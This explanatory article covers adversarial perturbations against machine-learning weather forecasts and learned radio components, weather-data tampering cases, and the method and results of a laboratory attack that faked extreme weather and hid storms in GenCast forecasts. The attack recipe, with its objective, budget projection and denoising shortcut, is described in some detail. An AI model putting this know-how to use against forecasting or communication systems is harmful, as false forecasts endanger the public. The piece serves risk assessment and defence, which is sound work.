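# Imperceptible adversarial attacks on machine learning in weather forecasting, wireless communication and other essential services

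## What adversarial perturbations are and where essential services use machine learning

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, computed to make the model give a wrong output. In 2013 and 2014, researchers first described how changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object. Services that the public depends on have since begun to use machine learning. Weather centres use it to issue global forecasts several times a day, engineers are building it into prototypes for the next generation of mobile networks, and the owners of wind and solar farms use weather forecasts to predict how much electricity they will generate. The inputs here are temperatures, pressures and radio samples, often millions at a time, and software does most of the checking.

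A random change of the same size usually has little effect on such a model. A simple hand calculation shows why a computed change can have a much larger effect.

### The gradient and a linear example

A trained model is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. The gradient of an output lists, for each input, how much that output would change if the input rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. An entry far from zero means the output is sensitive to that input, and the entry's sign shows whether the output would rise or fall.

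Neural networks consist of simple operations with known derivatives, so software can work backwards from the output by the chain rule and compute every entry of the gradient in one pass. This method, called backpropagation, is also used to train the network. One could instead find the gradient by changing each input slightly and rerunning the model, but five million inputs would require five million runs. The gradient an attacker would want is also useful to meteorologists. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that backpropagation can show which features of the starting state an extreme event depended on, with far less computation than the equivalent tools for physics-based models, which solve equations of atmospheric motion.

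The simplest model is a weighted sum, in which the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Its gradient is the list of weights. If there are 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, then changing one input by 0.01 up or down moves the output by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If every input changes by that amount and each change has the same sign as its weight, the output shifts by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n equal steps with random signs typically ends up about √n steps from zero, and √10,000 is 100, so the output shifts by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much for input changes of the same size.

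If a weighted sum has n inputs of equal weight w and each input changes by ε, the sum shifts by n·w·ε when the changes are aligned and typically by √n·w·ε when they are random. The ratio between the two shifts is √n, which is 10 for a hundred inputs and 1,000 for a million. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes a laboratory attack on GenCast, a forecasting model from Google. One global weather state in those experiments holds more than 5 million values, and a weighted sum of that length with equal weights would have a ratio above 2,200. This figure is only an illustration, because GenCast is not a weighted sum. When the limit on changes applies to each input separately, equal weights give the attacker the largest ratio, and the ratio shrinks if a few inputs carry nearly all the weight.

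This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which applied it to neural networks too, on the assumption that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum near any one input. That assumption has not held up well. It implies that an input and its perturbed version should lie in the same linear region, a zone where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the two in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Many tiny aligned changes do add up, but the √n formula cannot predict how far they will move a deep network's output, so the network has to be tested. Because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, a serious test recomputes it after every small step; Imgrund and his co-authors used 50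 steps.

### Measures of size

The simplest measure of a perturbation's size is its largest single change, which is 0.01 in the example and does not depend on how many inputs changed. The total energy does depend on this, because it is the sum of the squared changes, here 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. A cap on the largest change encourages the attacker to make small changes to all the inputs, whereas a cap on energy lets the attacker concentrate the perturbation on the inputs with the steepest gradient. Under an energy cap, the √n gap holds for a weighted sum whatever the weights are, because the best perturbation is proportional to the weights and a random one of equal energy typically has 1/√n of its effect.

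A defender can't tell from either number whether the change would stand out without comparing it with the noise. Suppose that each of the 10,000 inputs carries independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. The perturbation in each input is then one hundredth the size of the noise. Because the noise is random in sign, it typically shifts the output by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0, the same amount as the perturbation.

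This is why a perturbation budget, the largest change that a test allows the attacker, is most informative when stated relative to the normal noise of the input. In weather forecasting, the natural reference is the background error. Forecasting centres estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation, and the background error is the error of that forecast. For each variable, Imgrund and colleagues limited the perturbation's standard deviation to 0.25% of the background error's. They also required the perturbation to average zero so that it would not warm or cool the whole globe. Their abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is an interpretation in terms of satellites. The constraint in their optimisation limits the amount of noise but doesn't restrict how many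 values change, and it is the better basis for comparing budgets across papers.

Radio engineers measure a perturbation's strength by the perturbation-to-noise ratio, which is the received power of the adversarial signal divided by the receiver's noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a signal with 1% of the noise's amplitude has one ten-thousandth of its power, or −40 decibels. Weather papers report amplitudes and radio papers report powers, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared.

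### What "imperceptible" means here

In photographs, an "imperceptible" change is one that a person cannot see. That definition does not suit gridded weather data, because nobody reads through five million grid values. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, produces its starting conditions by combining around 60 million quality-controlled observations with a short-range forecast, and only automatic checks can work at that scale. Meteorologists call the resulting gridded estimate the analysis.

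In this setting, a perturbation is imperceptible if it is too small, or too consistent with normal data, for the checks in use to distinguish it from ordinary noise. The definition is deliberately tied to those checks, since the same perturbation may pass at one centre and fail at another, and a new statistical test may expose one that passed last year. Detection also depends on more than size. Wind and pressure are closely linked in the real atmosphere, so a tiny change that breaks the link could be easier to find than a larger one that preserves it. People mostly review the output, when forecasters look at the finished maps.

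### Jamming, falsification, poisoning and ordinary error

Other attacks on the same systems call for different defences. Jamming overpowers a radio signal with interference. It requires no knowledge of any model, and the operator notices because the connection fails. Crude falsification replaces a reading with an invented one, such as a station report of 20 °C where the surrounding estimate is 0 °C. An error that large looks much like the result of a broken thermometer, which quality control and data assimilation have dealt with for decades. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the fault becomes a lasting part of the model. An adversarial perturbation leaves the model unchanged, and the attacker has to supply a new one for each forecast or transmission.

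Natural error is harder to separate from an attack, because the two can look the same from the outside. In 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that produces its analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first version of the centre's machine-learning model, AIFS, then did noticeably worse when it started from the new analysis, even though nobody had attacked it. Its errors in temperature at two metres above ground rose by up to 20%. Learned models are also less dependable than physics-based ones for record-breaking storms, heat waves and cold waves, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026). Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)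 that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's track or intensity from one run to the next.

A badly wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The AIFS episode is also relevant to how exposed forecasting models are to attack, because an operational model reacted strongly to a change that its operators had made to its starting data for good reasons. ECMWF responded by training the model further on the new kind of analysis, which works for a lasting change in the data but would do little against a perturbation that differs every time.

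### What a learned weather model takes in and gives out

A learned weather model fits a function to decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. ECMWF lists the inputs to its ensemble model in a public description, *AIFS ENS v2* (2026). On a global grid with points about 31 km apart, the model takes temperature, wind and the height of the pressure surfaces at 14 levels of the atmosphere, and humidity at most of them. Surface inputs include pressure, sea temperature, air temperature at two metres, soil moisture and the state of the waves. Some inputs describe fixed or predictable things such as terrain, coastlines and the time of day.

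Out come most of the same fields six hours later, along with others that the model only produces: rain, snowfall, cloud, sunlight reaching the ground, and wind at 100 metres, which is roughly where a wind turbine stands. The model then takes its own output as the next input. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast. In the notation of Beucler and colleagues, each step of a typical single-forecast model is

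x̂(t+Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t−Δt), …),

where x is the state of the atmosphere and f is the part that the network has learned. A change to the first state feeds into every later one.

Weather is chaotic, so small disturbances in the atmosphere can grow. Beucler and colleagues note that models trained on past analyses can show a muted butterfly effect, in which small initial disturbances fail to spread as they would in the real atmosphere. Together with the laboratory attack on GenCast, this suggests that a model can respond weakly to random disturbances but sharply to aligned ones. If so, checking that the forecast holds steady when random noise is added to the inputs is a poor test of safety.

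Forecasters also run the model many times to gauge uncertainty. ECMWF produces 51 forecasts, four times a day. Beucler and colleagues describe a general scheme in which all members of such an ensemble share one initial state and differ in their random numbers or model version. An altered initial state would affect every member, so agreement among them would not prove that the starting data were sound.

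That starting state still comes mostly from physics-based systems. AIFS, for example, begins from the analysis of ECMWF's IFS. An attacker who altered observations would therefore have to get the change through data assimilation before it could reach the learned model. Some newer designs remove that stage. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that takes in the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows and forecasts from them without an analysis. The prototype runs daily in real time, on data that pass through the same acquisition and pre-processing system as operational data. ECMWF lists real-time quality control among the remaining challenges. Quality control would matter more without data assimilation, which weighs each reading against a short-range forecast.

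### What learned components do in a radio

A radio receiver has to recover the transmitted bits from a waveform that has bounced off buildings and picked up noise. Conventional receivers do this in hand-designed stages. They estimate how the path distorted the signal, undo the distortion, decide which symbols arrived and correct the remaining errors. A learned component is a neural network that replaces one or more consecutive stages. It takes a block of received samples and may output an estimate of the path or a probability for each bit. Other neural networks identify the type of signal being transmitted. In the software that manages a whole wireless network, a model may use reported measurements to point an antenna beam or divide power among users. Wrong outputs from these models could therefore lose a message or misdirect a beam.

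A more radical design trains transmitter and receiver together. Ordinary systems compress a picture, then separately protect the compressed bits against transmission errors. Joint source-channel coding combines these steps, and its neural version, DeepJSCC, maps features of the picture directly onto the transmitted waveform. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* that the receiver can still reconstruct something useful over a very poor channel, but that conventional digital encryption is difficult to apply because the signal behaves almost like an analogue one.

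### What is in operation in 2026

Weather services have been quick to adopt machine learning. ECMWF began operational forecasts with AIFS on 25 February 2025, and says this was the first time a global data-driven model joined the operational service of an international centre. The second version went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as an upgrade to the physics-based IFS (ECMWF, 2026). In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) lists three operational systems: a single-forecast model called AIGFS, an ensemble, and a hybrid that combines learned and physics-based forecasts. NOAA's *Change Log* dates the first version of AIGFS to December 2025.

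Germany's weather service, DWD, put its machine-learning model, AICON, into operation on 2 March 2026. According to the press release *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026), AICON complements the physics-based ICON, which remains central to the forecasting system, and human advice remains decisive in critical situations. Canada followed in May with a system that combines the two kinds of model differently. It runs a physics-based model and nudges its large-scale patterns towards those of a learned model, while the small-scale patterns behind heavy rain and severe storms evolve according to the physics (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026). An error in the learned model would enter the forecast through the large-scale patterns.

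The US National Hurricane Center has used machine-learning models since June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts that its specialists consult, though they still decide which guidance to follow. Britain's Met Office is more cautious. In *Exploring future forecasting*, a blog post from late 2026, it reports that the physics-based approach still underpins the national forecast and severe weather warnings, and that it is using experimental sandboxes to assess Google's WeatherNext 3, which can take in live satellite feeds directly.

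These services generally keep a physics-based model running beside or underneath the learned one, so forecasters can compare the two. A disagreement may show that the learned model has responded too strongly to something in the data. But at ECMWF both models start from the same analysis, so false data could skew both forecasts in the same way and produce no disagreement.

Radio is at an earlier stage. Liu and colleagues report numerous DeepJSCC prototypes and say that the security problems need solving before commercial adoption. The radio branch of the International Telecommunication Union has named AI combined with communication as one of six usage scenarios for 6G, the generation of mobile networks that industry expects around 2030. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a standards organisation for mobile networks, was still discussing candidate technologies for 6G security when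 Liu and colleagues wrote. These plans and prototypes don't show how many learned components today's commercial 5G equipment contains, so an operator has to ask its suppliers about each stage of the receiver.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradient. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs and has to infer from them how sensitive the model is to changes in its input. How seriously to take a laboratory result often depends on which kind of access the attacker had, because most of the strongest attacks assume white-box access.

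The white-box assumption is realistic for AIFS because ECMWF publishes the parameters of its operational ensemble model, in a 2.55-gigabyte file, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. Imgrund and colleagues also justify their white-box assumption on the ground that the leading weather models are generally open. This openness also made their test possible, and defenders can use the same files to run similar tests.

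Other services fall between the two cases. NOAA's AIGFS and the Canadian model both build on GraphCast, an open-source weather model from Google DeepMind, and NOAA created the members of a demonstration ensemble by further training the original GraphCast parameters. An outsider who lacks the final version may therefore still have a similar model. Testing is needed to show whether a perturbation computed on that model would also mislead the operational one, and a service should not assume that its fine-tuning protects it.

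A true black-box attacker would find a weather service harder to attack than an online image classifier. The forecasts are public, but the attacker cannot submit trial inputs and see the results, and observing outputs alone reveals little about the gradient. An attacker may get even less information from a learned radio receiver if its outputs never leave the device. Even full white-box access provides only the direction in which to change the data. To make the change, the attacker also needs some control over an instrument, a transmission link or a processing system.

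## Finding who could alter the inputs

An assessor can find out who could alter a model's inputs by tracing the data from the model back to the sensors and identifying who can change it at each step. These people include technicians who recalibrate thermometers, engineers who update the processing software, and intruders who take over their accounts.

### From the sensor to the forecasting centre

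Weather observations come from land stations, sea buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. The organisations that run them answer to different governments and have different incentives, as Imgrund and colleagues point out. The table lists the steps the data passes through on its way to the model, with an estimate of how much of the model's input a person could alter from each one.

| Step | Who can write to the data | What a change there could reach |
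|---|---|---|
| Land station or sea buoy | Maintenance staff and anyone who can get to the sensor | The area around one point |
| Weather balloon | The launch crew and anyone who interferes with its navigation signals | A column of air near one site |
| Aircraft and ships | Their operators and the companies that relay their reports | Points along busy routes |
| Satellite | Its operator and anyone who breaks into the operator's systems | The whole globe, for a satellite in polar orbit |
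| Satellite ground station | Staff, software suppliers and intruders | Data from every satellite it serves |
| Exchange between countries | The sending weather service and whoever runs the relays | Everything the sender contributes |
| Forecasting centre | Staff, software suppliers and intruders | Any value in the analysis |

Access generally gets harder further along this path, where an attacker could alter more of the data. A thermometer may stand in a field behind a fence, but it supplies a handful of the 60 million or so observations behind an ECMWF analysis. Far fewer people can access the finished analysis, but anyone who could edit it could set every value that the model receives, after quality control and data assimilation were complete. An assessor should find out which accounts can overwrite the file between the end of data assimilation and the start of the forecast. The GenCast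 experiment changed gridded data of this kind directly.

A weather balloon's instrument package calculates the wind from its own drift, which it usually measures by satellite navigation. An attacker could therefore corrupt a wind profile from a distance by sending false navigation signals.

National weather services share their observations because a global forecast needs data from everywhere. A centre that receives a foreign report can compare it with neighbouring stations and with its own short-range forecast, but it can't send somebody to inspect the thermometer. A digital signature would show who sent the report, but not whether someone had tampered with the sensor. Private companies supply observations too. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study of attacks on the weather model FourCastNet, warns that attackers could reach a model's inputs through third-party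 providers with weaker security. A weather service that buys such data needs to know who can change it before delivery and how soon the company would report a break-in.

### Satellites and their operators

Satellites supply about nine-tenths of all assimilated data, according to Imgrund and colleagues, who put the share at nearly 90% in one passage and over 90% in another. This share is a poor guide to satellites' influence on the forecast, because neighbouring satellite readings repeat much of the same information, while a balloon from a remote island may provide the only direct wind measurements for hundreds of kilometres.

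ECMWF depends heavily on satellite instruments that belong to other organisations. Imgrund and colleagues say that roughly 100 satellites contribute to its analysis. By their count, three US organisations (NOAA, NASA and the Navy) operate 49 of these, the European organisations EUMETSAT and ESA operate 14, and two Chinese agencies operate three. India, Japan and Taiwan are among the other operators they name. An attacker may need fewer separate break-ins than there are satellites, since several satellites may send data through the same ground station or share processing software.

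Imgrund and colleagues consider an attacker who controls one satellite in polar orbit. It can scan the whole Earth in about 12 hours, so its data cover almost every point of the model's grid twice a day. They list several possible routes for an attack: insider sabotage, tampering with transmissions, a break-in at a ground command centre, and security flaws in the satellite itself. They are more worried about an operator that alters its own data as part of a strategic attack on another country. An operator wouldn't have to break into anything, and anyone reviewing its access logs would see only authorised staff at work.

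These routes are plausible, but the experiment tested none of them. It began with the changes already in the grid.

### Radio inputs

A radio receiver takes in whatever energy reaches its antenna on the right frequency, so anyone within range can add to its input without a password or a break-in.

Keeping people off the site does little to prevent this, as a rough calculation shows. A receiver on a 20-megahertz channel typically has a noise power of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ watts. In open space, a simple antenna one kilometre from a 3.5-gigahertz transmitter picks up about 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the transmitted power. The transmitter would therefore need about 9 milliwatts (4 × 10⁻¹³ ÷ 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts) to match the receiver's noise, a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels. Mobile phones can transmit at about 200 milliwatts. In open space, ten times the distance takes a hundred times the power, and buildings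 and hills can raise the power needed many times over.

An attacker can add radio energy to a received signal much more easily than a chosen perturbation. The attacker's signal changes in strength and timing on its way to the receiver, and it has to line up with somebody else's transmission. A laboratory result for a learned receiver therefore depends on how much the attacker knows about the path and the timing.

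Models that manage a whole network can also receive false data from customers' devices. If a model steers antenna beams using signal measurements from phones, every customer's phone supplies part of its input. The operator should list the inputs that come from customers' devices and check what happens when one device reports a false value.

### The temperature jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026 somebody appears to have tampered with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Its readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the station's highest temperature of the day. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the daily high to settle bets on the weather in Paris.

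The second jump was stranger than the first. The temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading climbed from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Relative humidity falls when air warms without gaining moisture, so the drop could have come from a heat source held near the instruments or from a gust of warm, dry air. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports stronger evidence of tampering from an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

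Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, had phone alerts set for extreme swings in the weather. He was watching this station because his firm certifies insurance policies for clients there. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both spikes to Météo-France, the national weather service, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). After the first spike, people on the association's forum were still considering ordinary explanations such as user error. They turned their attention to the bets after the second, Hallali said in The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*.

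Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual. One trader staked $119 on the 15 April temperature and made a $21,398 profit, about 180 times the stake. Those odds implied that the result had just over a 0.5% chance of happening. According to NPR, the winning bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager.

Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. The 4 May date comes from *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), in which ANJ, the French gambling regulator, announced on 17 July that it had ordered internet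 providers to block Polymarket. Even then, the regulator wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket responded that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. Forum users have speculated that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter.

Polymarket has settled its Paris bets with readings from Le Bourget airport since 19 April. This moved the incentive to another sensor.

If somebody did heat the thermometer, this was crude falsification and had nothing to do with machine learning, because the bets depended on the reading itself and not on a forecast. The change was also far larger than the GenCast experiment allowed. If the background error for temperature had a standard deviation of 1 °C, the limit in that experiment would be 0.0025 °C, and the second Paris jump was 2,000 times as large.

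The people who raised the alarm cared about one number at one airport, and a forecasting centre can't count on such attention for every observation it receives. A change of a few thousandths of a degree also would not have set off Hallali's alert.

### Older tampering and a break-in at NOAA

People have tampered with weather data for money for well over a century. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska cites an 1871 New York Times report about speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspaper offices. These schemes targeted the sensor, the staff and the transmission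 link, all of which a modern assessor would check. The US Weather Bureau asked newspapers to reject any report with erasures, which could catch changes made in transit but not a false number written down by a bribed official.

Parametric insurance can create a similar motive. Hallali's firm certifies these policies, which pay out when a measurement meets a set condition and require no proof of loss. A drought policy could pay out because a blocked funnel made a rain gauge record too little rain. The sums bet on weather are also growing. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports company figures showing that climate and weather trading on Kalshi, another betting platform, grew by 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion annually.

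Arif and colleagues recount a September 2014 cyberattack on the US weather agency NOAA, in which intruders compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted feeds of satellite images. Their account is second-hand and doesn't mention any falsified data. A missing feed is easier to notice than a false one, because the centre expects the data at a known time. The incident still matters to an assessor because the intruders could disrupt systems that deliver satellite data.

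### Would an attacker bother with a computed perturbation?

None of these incidents involved an adversarial perturbation. The attacks described by Imgrund and colleagues and by Arif and colleagues took place in the laboratory. In 2025, Imgrund's group presented its attack as the first against AI-based weather forecasting and wrote that nobody had yet raised significant security concerns about the openly published models.

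A lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for jamming, which operators notice. A perturbation that passed every check would leave only a wrong forecast, and wrong forecasts are common. There is no basis here for estimating an annual probability for the threat.

Imperceptible adversarial attacks will probably be rare, mainly because most attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Someone betting on a temperature reading can heat the thermometer, someone trying to cut a radio link can jam it, and someone trying to frighten a city can forge a warning without altering the forecast.

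Attacking a weather forecast with a computed perturbation requires far more. The attacker must change many values at once and needs a good estimate of the atmospheric state the forecasting centre is about to use, early enough to compute the perturbation and insert it. ECMWF runs four ensembles a day, so hiding a storm for two days would also mean misleading eight forecasts in a row, each started from a new analysis. If the attacker missed one, the storm could reappear on the forecasters' maps.

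The attack needs little computing power. Imgrund and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with four graphics processors, and they have published their code. The difficulty lies mostly in getting write access, but a state that operates weather satellites already has write access to their data, which somewhat weakens the objection. Such a state can also afford specialists who understand data assimilation, and it may be able to spend years preparing.

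States may also have a reason to avoid the cheap methods. The apparent tampering in Paris led to a police investigation within a month, and jamming shows the victim that someone is interfering. A false forecast could pass for an ordinary bad one, which would suit a government that wanted to do damage without provoking retaliation. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker might falsify regional wind forecasts to cause economic harm, invent extreme weather to cause disruption, or hide a real disaster so that people fail to prepare. Hackers linked to a state have already sought quiet access to other infrastructure. Arif and colleagues cite hackers linked to China who infiltrated about ten US telecommunications companies, collected data on legal wiretaps and listened to government conversations. That was espionage, which is not evidence that the same hackers would falsify measurements.

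One bad forecast may pass as bad luck, but a series of them traced to one country's satellite would not. A state that corrupted the data it shares would also risk spoiling its own forecasts, unless it kept a clean copy. Governments have other deniable ways to do harm, many with more predictable results than trying to manipulate a weather forecast.

Some private attackers might want secrecy as well. A gambler needs only one false reading, but an electricity trader could profit repeatedly from slightly wrong wind forecasts, as long as rival traders relied on them and nobody noticed. Heating a sensor with a hairdryer wouldn't help the trader, who would need write access to the data, most likely through an insider or a break-in at a supplier.

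The "cheaper methods" objection is therefore convincing for gamblers, vandals and most criminals. For an ordinary service, it makes sense to deal first with exposed sensors, jamming and stolen accounts, which are more likely problems. Better control of accounts would also close some of the routes a computed attack would need. The objection is much weaker where a foreign government runs the instruments, because that government already has the access that most attackers would struggle to get.

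## Testing a weather model against worst-case input changes

An attacker with write access to a weather model's inputs could change them in countless ways, most of which would barely affect the forecast. An assessor needs to know how much damage the worst small change could do. To find it, researchers choose a false forecast, cap the size of the input change, and search within the cap for the change that brings the model's output closest to the false forecast. As a formula, they look for the perturbation δ that

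minimises A(f(x + δ)), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε,

where x is the true starting state, f is the forecasting model and ε is the perturbation budget. The function A measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. The search usually starts from no change at all and follows the gradient of A downhill in small steps, shrinking δ whenever it exceeds the budget.

A successful search proves that a harmful change exists for that model and that day's weather, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better search might have found one.

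### The objective and the cap in the GenCast experiment

GenCast works from two weather states 12 hours apart, X(t) and X(t−1), and Imgrund and colleagues perturbed both. Their version of the problem was to

minimise A(f(X(t) + δ(t), X(t−1) + δ(t−1))), subject to μᵥ = 0 and σᵥ ≤ ε for every variable v,

where μᵥ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes to one variable, such as temperature, over the whole grid.

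They built A from a region and a quantity to measure there. To fake a gale over London, for example, the region is the grid points between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east, and A is minus the lowest wind speed among them. Making A as small as possible raises that lowest speed, so the forecast becomes windy across the whole region.

After each step, the program brings the perturbation back within the limits. It subtracts the mean of each variable's changes and, if their standard deviation is above ε, scales them all down by the same factor. If the temperature changes had a standard deviation of 0.005 °C and the limit was 0.0025 °C, the program would halve them all.

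Limiting the standard deviation to ε caps the total energy of the changes, because the standard deviation of changes that average zero is the square root of their mean square. It doesn't directly limit the largest change. The grid has 65,160 points, so an attacker who concentrated all of a variable's allowed change at one point could shift the value there by about √65,160, or 255, times ε. Anyone repeating the test should therefore record the largest single change as well as the standard deviation.

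### Computing a gradient through repeated denoising

GenCast is a diffusion model, so it makes a forecast by gradually removing random noise. To predict the weather 12 hours ahead, it starts with a globe of random values and removes some of the noise in each of 40 rounds, using the two latest weather states as a guide, until a plausible weather map remains. It then treats that map as the newest state and repeats the process for the next 12 hours. Different random starting values produce the different members of an ensemble.

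A two-day forecast takes four 12-hour steps, or 160 rounds of denoising. Backpropagation would have to pass through all of them, which Imgrund and colleagues considered computationally infeasible. GenCast's training avoids the same problem by working on one round at a time.

Even a single round gives an unreliable gradient. A perturbation that works with one set of random values may fail with another. A change in the inputs can alter the forecast substantially in the early rounds, when the map is mostly noise, but can only adjust details near the end.

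During the search, the team replaced the 40 denoising rounds per forecast step with two, so four forecast steps needed only eight rounds. It drew one noise level at random from the noisier half of the range and one from the cleaner half, and denoised at each in turn. Because each of the 50 search steps used fresh random values, the perturbation had to work for many different draws. The team measured the final effect as the median over an ensemble of five GenCast forecasts.

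This approximation made a large difference. When the team went back to the single round used in training, the average forecast shift fell to 59% of the full attack's for wind, 72% for temperature and 34% for rain. When they also removed the refinements to the search steps, the shift for rain fell to 18%, so an assessor who ran this simplified search might have called the model robust.

### False extremes in 100 cities

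For the main experiment, the team drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Suez, Leipzig, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. For each place, they picked a random time in 2022 and tried to raise the forecast wind, temperature or rainfall by altering the data from two days earlier. The data came from ERA5, ECMWF's archive of past weather reconstructed by data assimilation. The limits on these changes ranged from 0.02% to 0.25%, measured against the background error.

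| Forecast quantity | Average rise at the 0.25% budget | Budget at which the average rise became extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed at 10 metres | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature at 2 metres | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% |
| Rain over 12 hours | 221 mm | below 0.05% |

The rise in wind speed equals 111 km/h, close to the 119 km/h at which a tropical storm becomes a hurricane. A forecaster who saw a city's temperature jump by 24.6 °C would probably suspect a fault. But the smaller budgets are more worrying, because a third of the cap was enough to produce a false extreme that a forecaster might believe.

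To set the threshold for an "extreme" value, the team took the largest departure from the normal value for the date, for each place and year. It then found the level that 99% of those yearly maxima stay below, and averaged this level over the globe. At a typical place, a departure that large would occur about once a century. The paper also describes the threshold as the top 1% of measurements at each location, but departures in that range would occur several times a year. Because the threshold is a global average, it will be too low for some cities and too high for others.

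The team compared its method with two existing attacks on diffusion models. AdvDM came from work on preventing image generators from imitating artists, and DP-Attacker targets models that control robots. Both rely on a single noise level. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the 0.25% budget, and only DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures.

Attacks on places farther from the equator needed somewhat larger perturbations. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid points are closer together near the poles. They suggest a more even grid but don't expect it to remove the weakness, because attacks on even the most resistant places needed less than the full perturbation budget.

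### What the percentages measure

The abstract's figure of less than 0.1% of the measurements probably comes from the budgets of 0.08% or less that were enough to produce false extremes. In the final version of the paper, presented at the security conference CCS in 2025, those percentages measure the amount of added noise, not the share of readings altered.

Imgrund and colleagues roughly estimate the limit for one satellite. Because about 100 satellites are in use, they assume that an average one accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. The total is usually larger than the background error, so they regard 0.25% of the background error as a cautious limit. To estimate the background error, they ran GenCast for a single step from past states and compared the results with ERA5.

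It is less clear exactly how large the perturbation was. The paper defines ε as the perturbation's own standard deviation, but it also describes the cap as a limit on the "increase in noise". Suppose the background error is 1 °C. If ε is 0.25% of it, the perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.0025 °C, the figure used for the Paris comparison above. If the total noise may rise by 0.25%, the perturbation can be much larger, because independent errors combine through their squares:

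ε = √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07 °C.

The slides by Imgrund and colleagues show the attacker's noise as a separate term with a far smaller variance than the natural noise, which is consistent with both figures. The definition of ε supports 0.0025 °C, but the paper's detection rates fit 0.07 °C better. Both are small compared with the background error, but they differ by a factor of 28. A defender who reruns the published code should measure the perturbation directly.

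### Hiding storms and a heat wave

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide or move three historical events by altering the data two and a half days before each peak, within the 0.25% budget.

Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast correctly predicted intense rain from the unaltered data, but predicted no rain in the target region from the perturbed data. A forecaster would have found the perturbed forecast believable, because its intermediate maps showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land.

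The attack also removed the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast, but less convincingly. Although the researchers targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, the heat vanished from neighbouring areas too. Forecast temperatures on land around the North Sea fell to between 5 °C and 10 °C, which would look suspicious in the middle of a heat wave. The attack was designed to make the forecast temperature as low as possible, and the researchers expect that aiming for a specific temperature would have avoided the overshoot.

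For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the team tried to move the predicted storm. They lowered the forecast wind at the true landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast, and the predicted track bent towards the false destination. They traced the storm by its lowest air pressure, which wasn't part of the objective. The pressure moved with the wind, so comparing the two forecast fields would not necessarily expose the change.

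These three cases were hand-picked, so they show that concealment is possible but not how often it works. The 100 random cities are better evidence of an attack's success rate, but they cover only invented extremes, not concealed ones.

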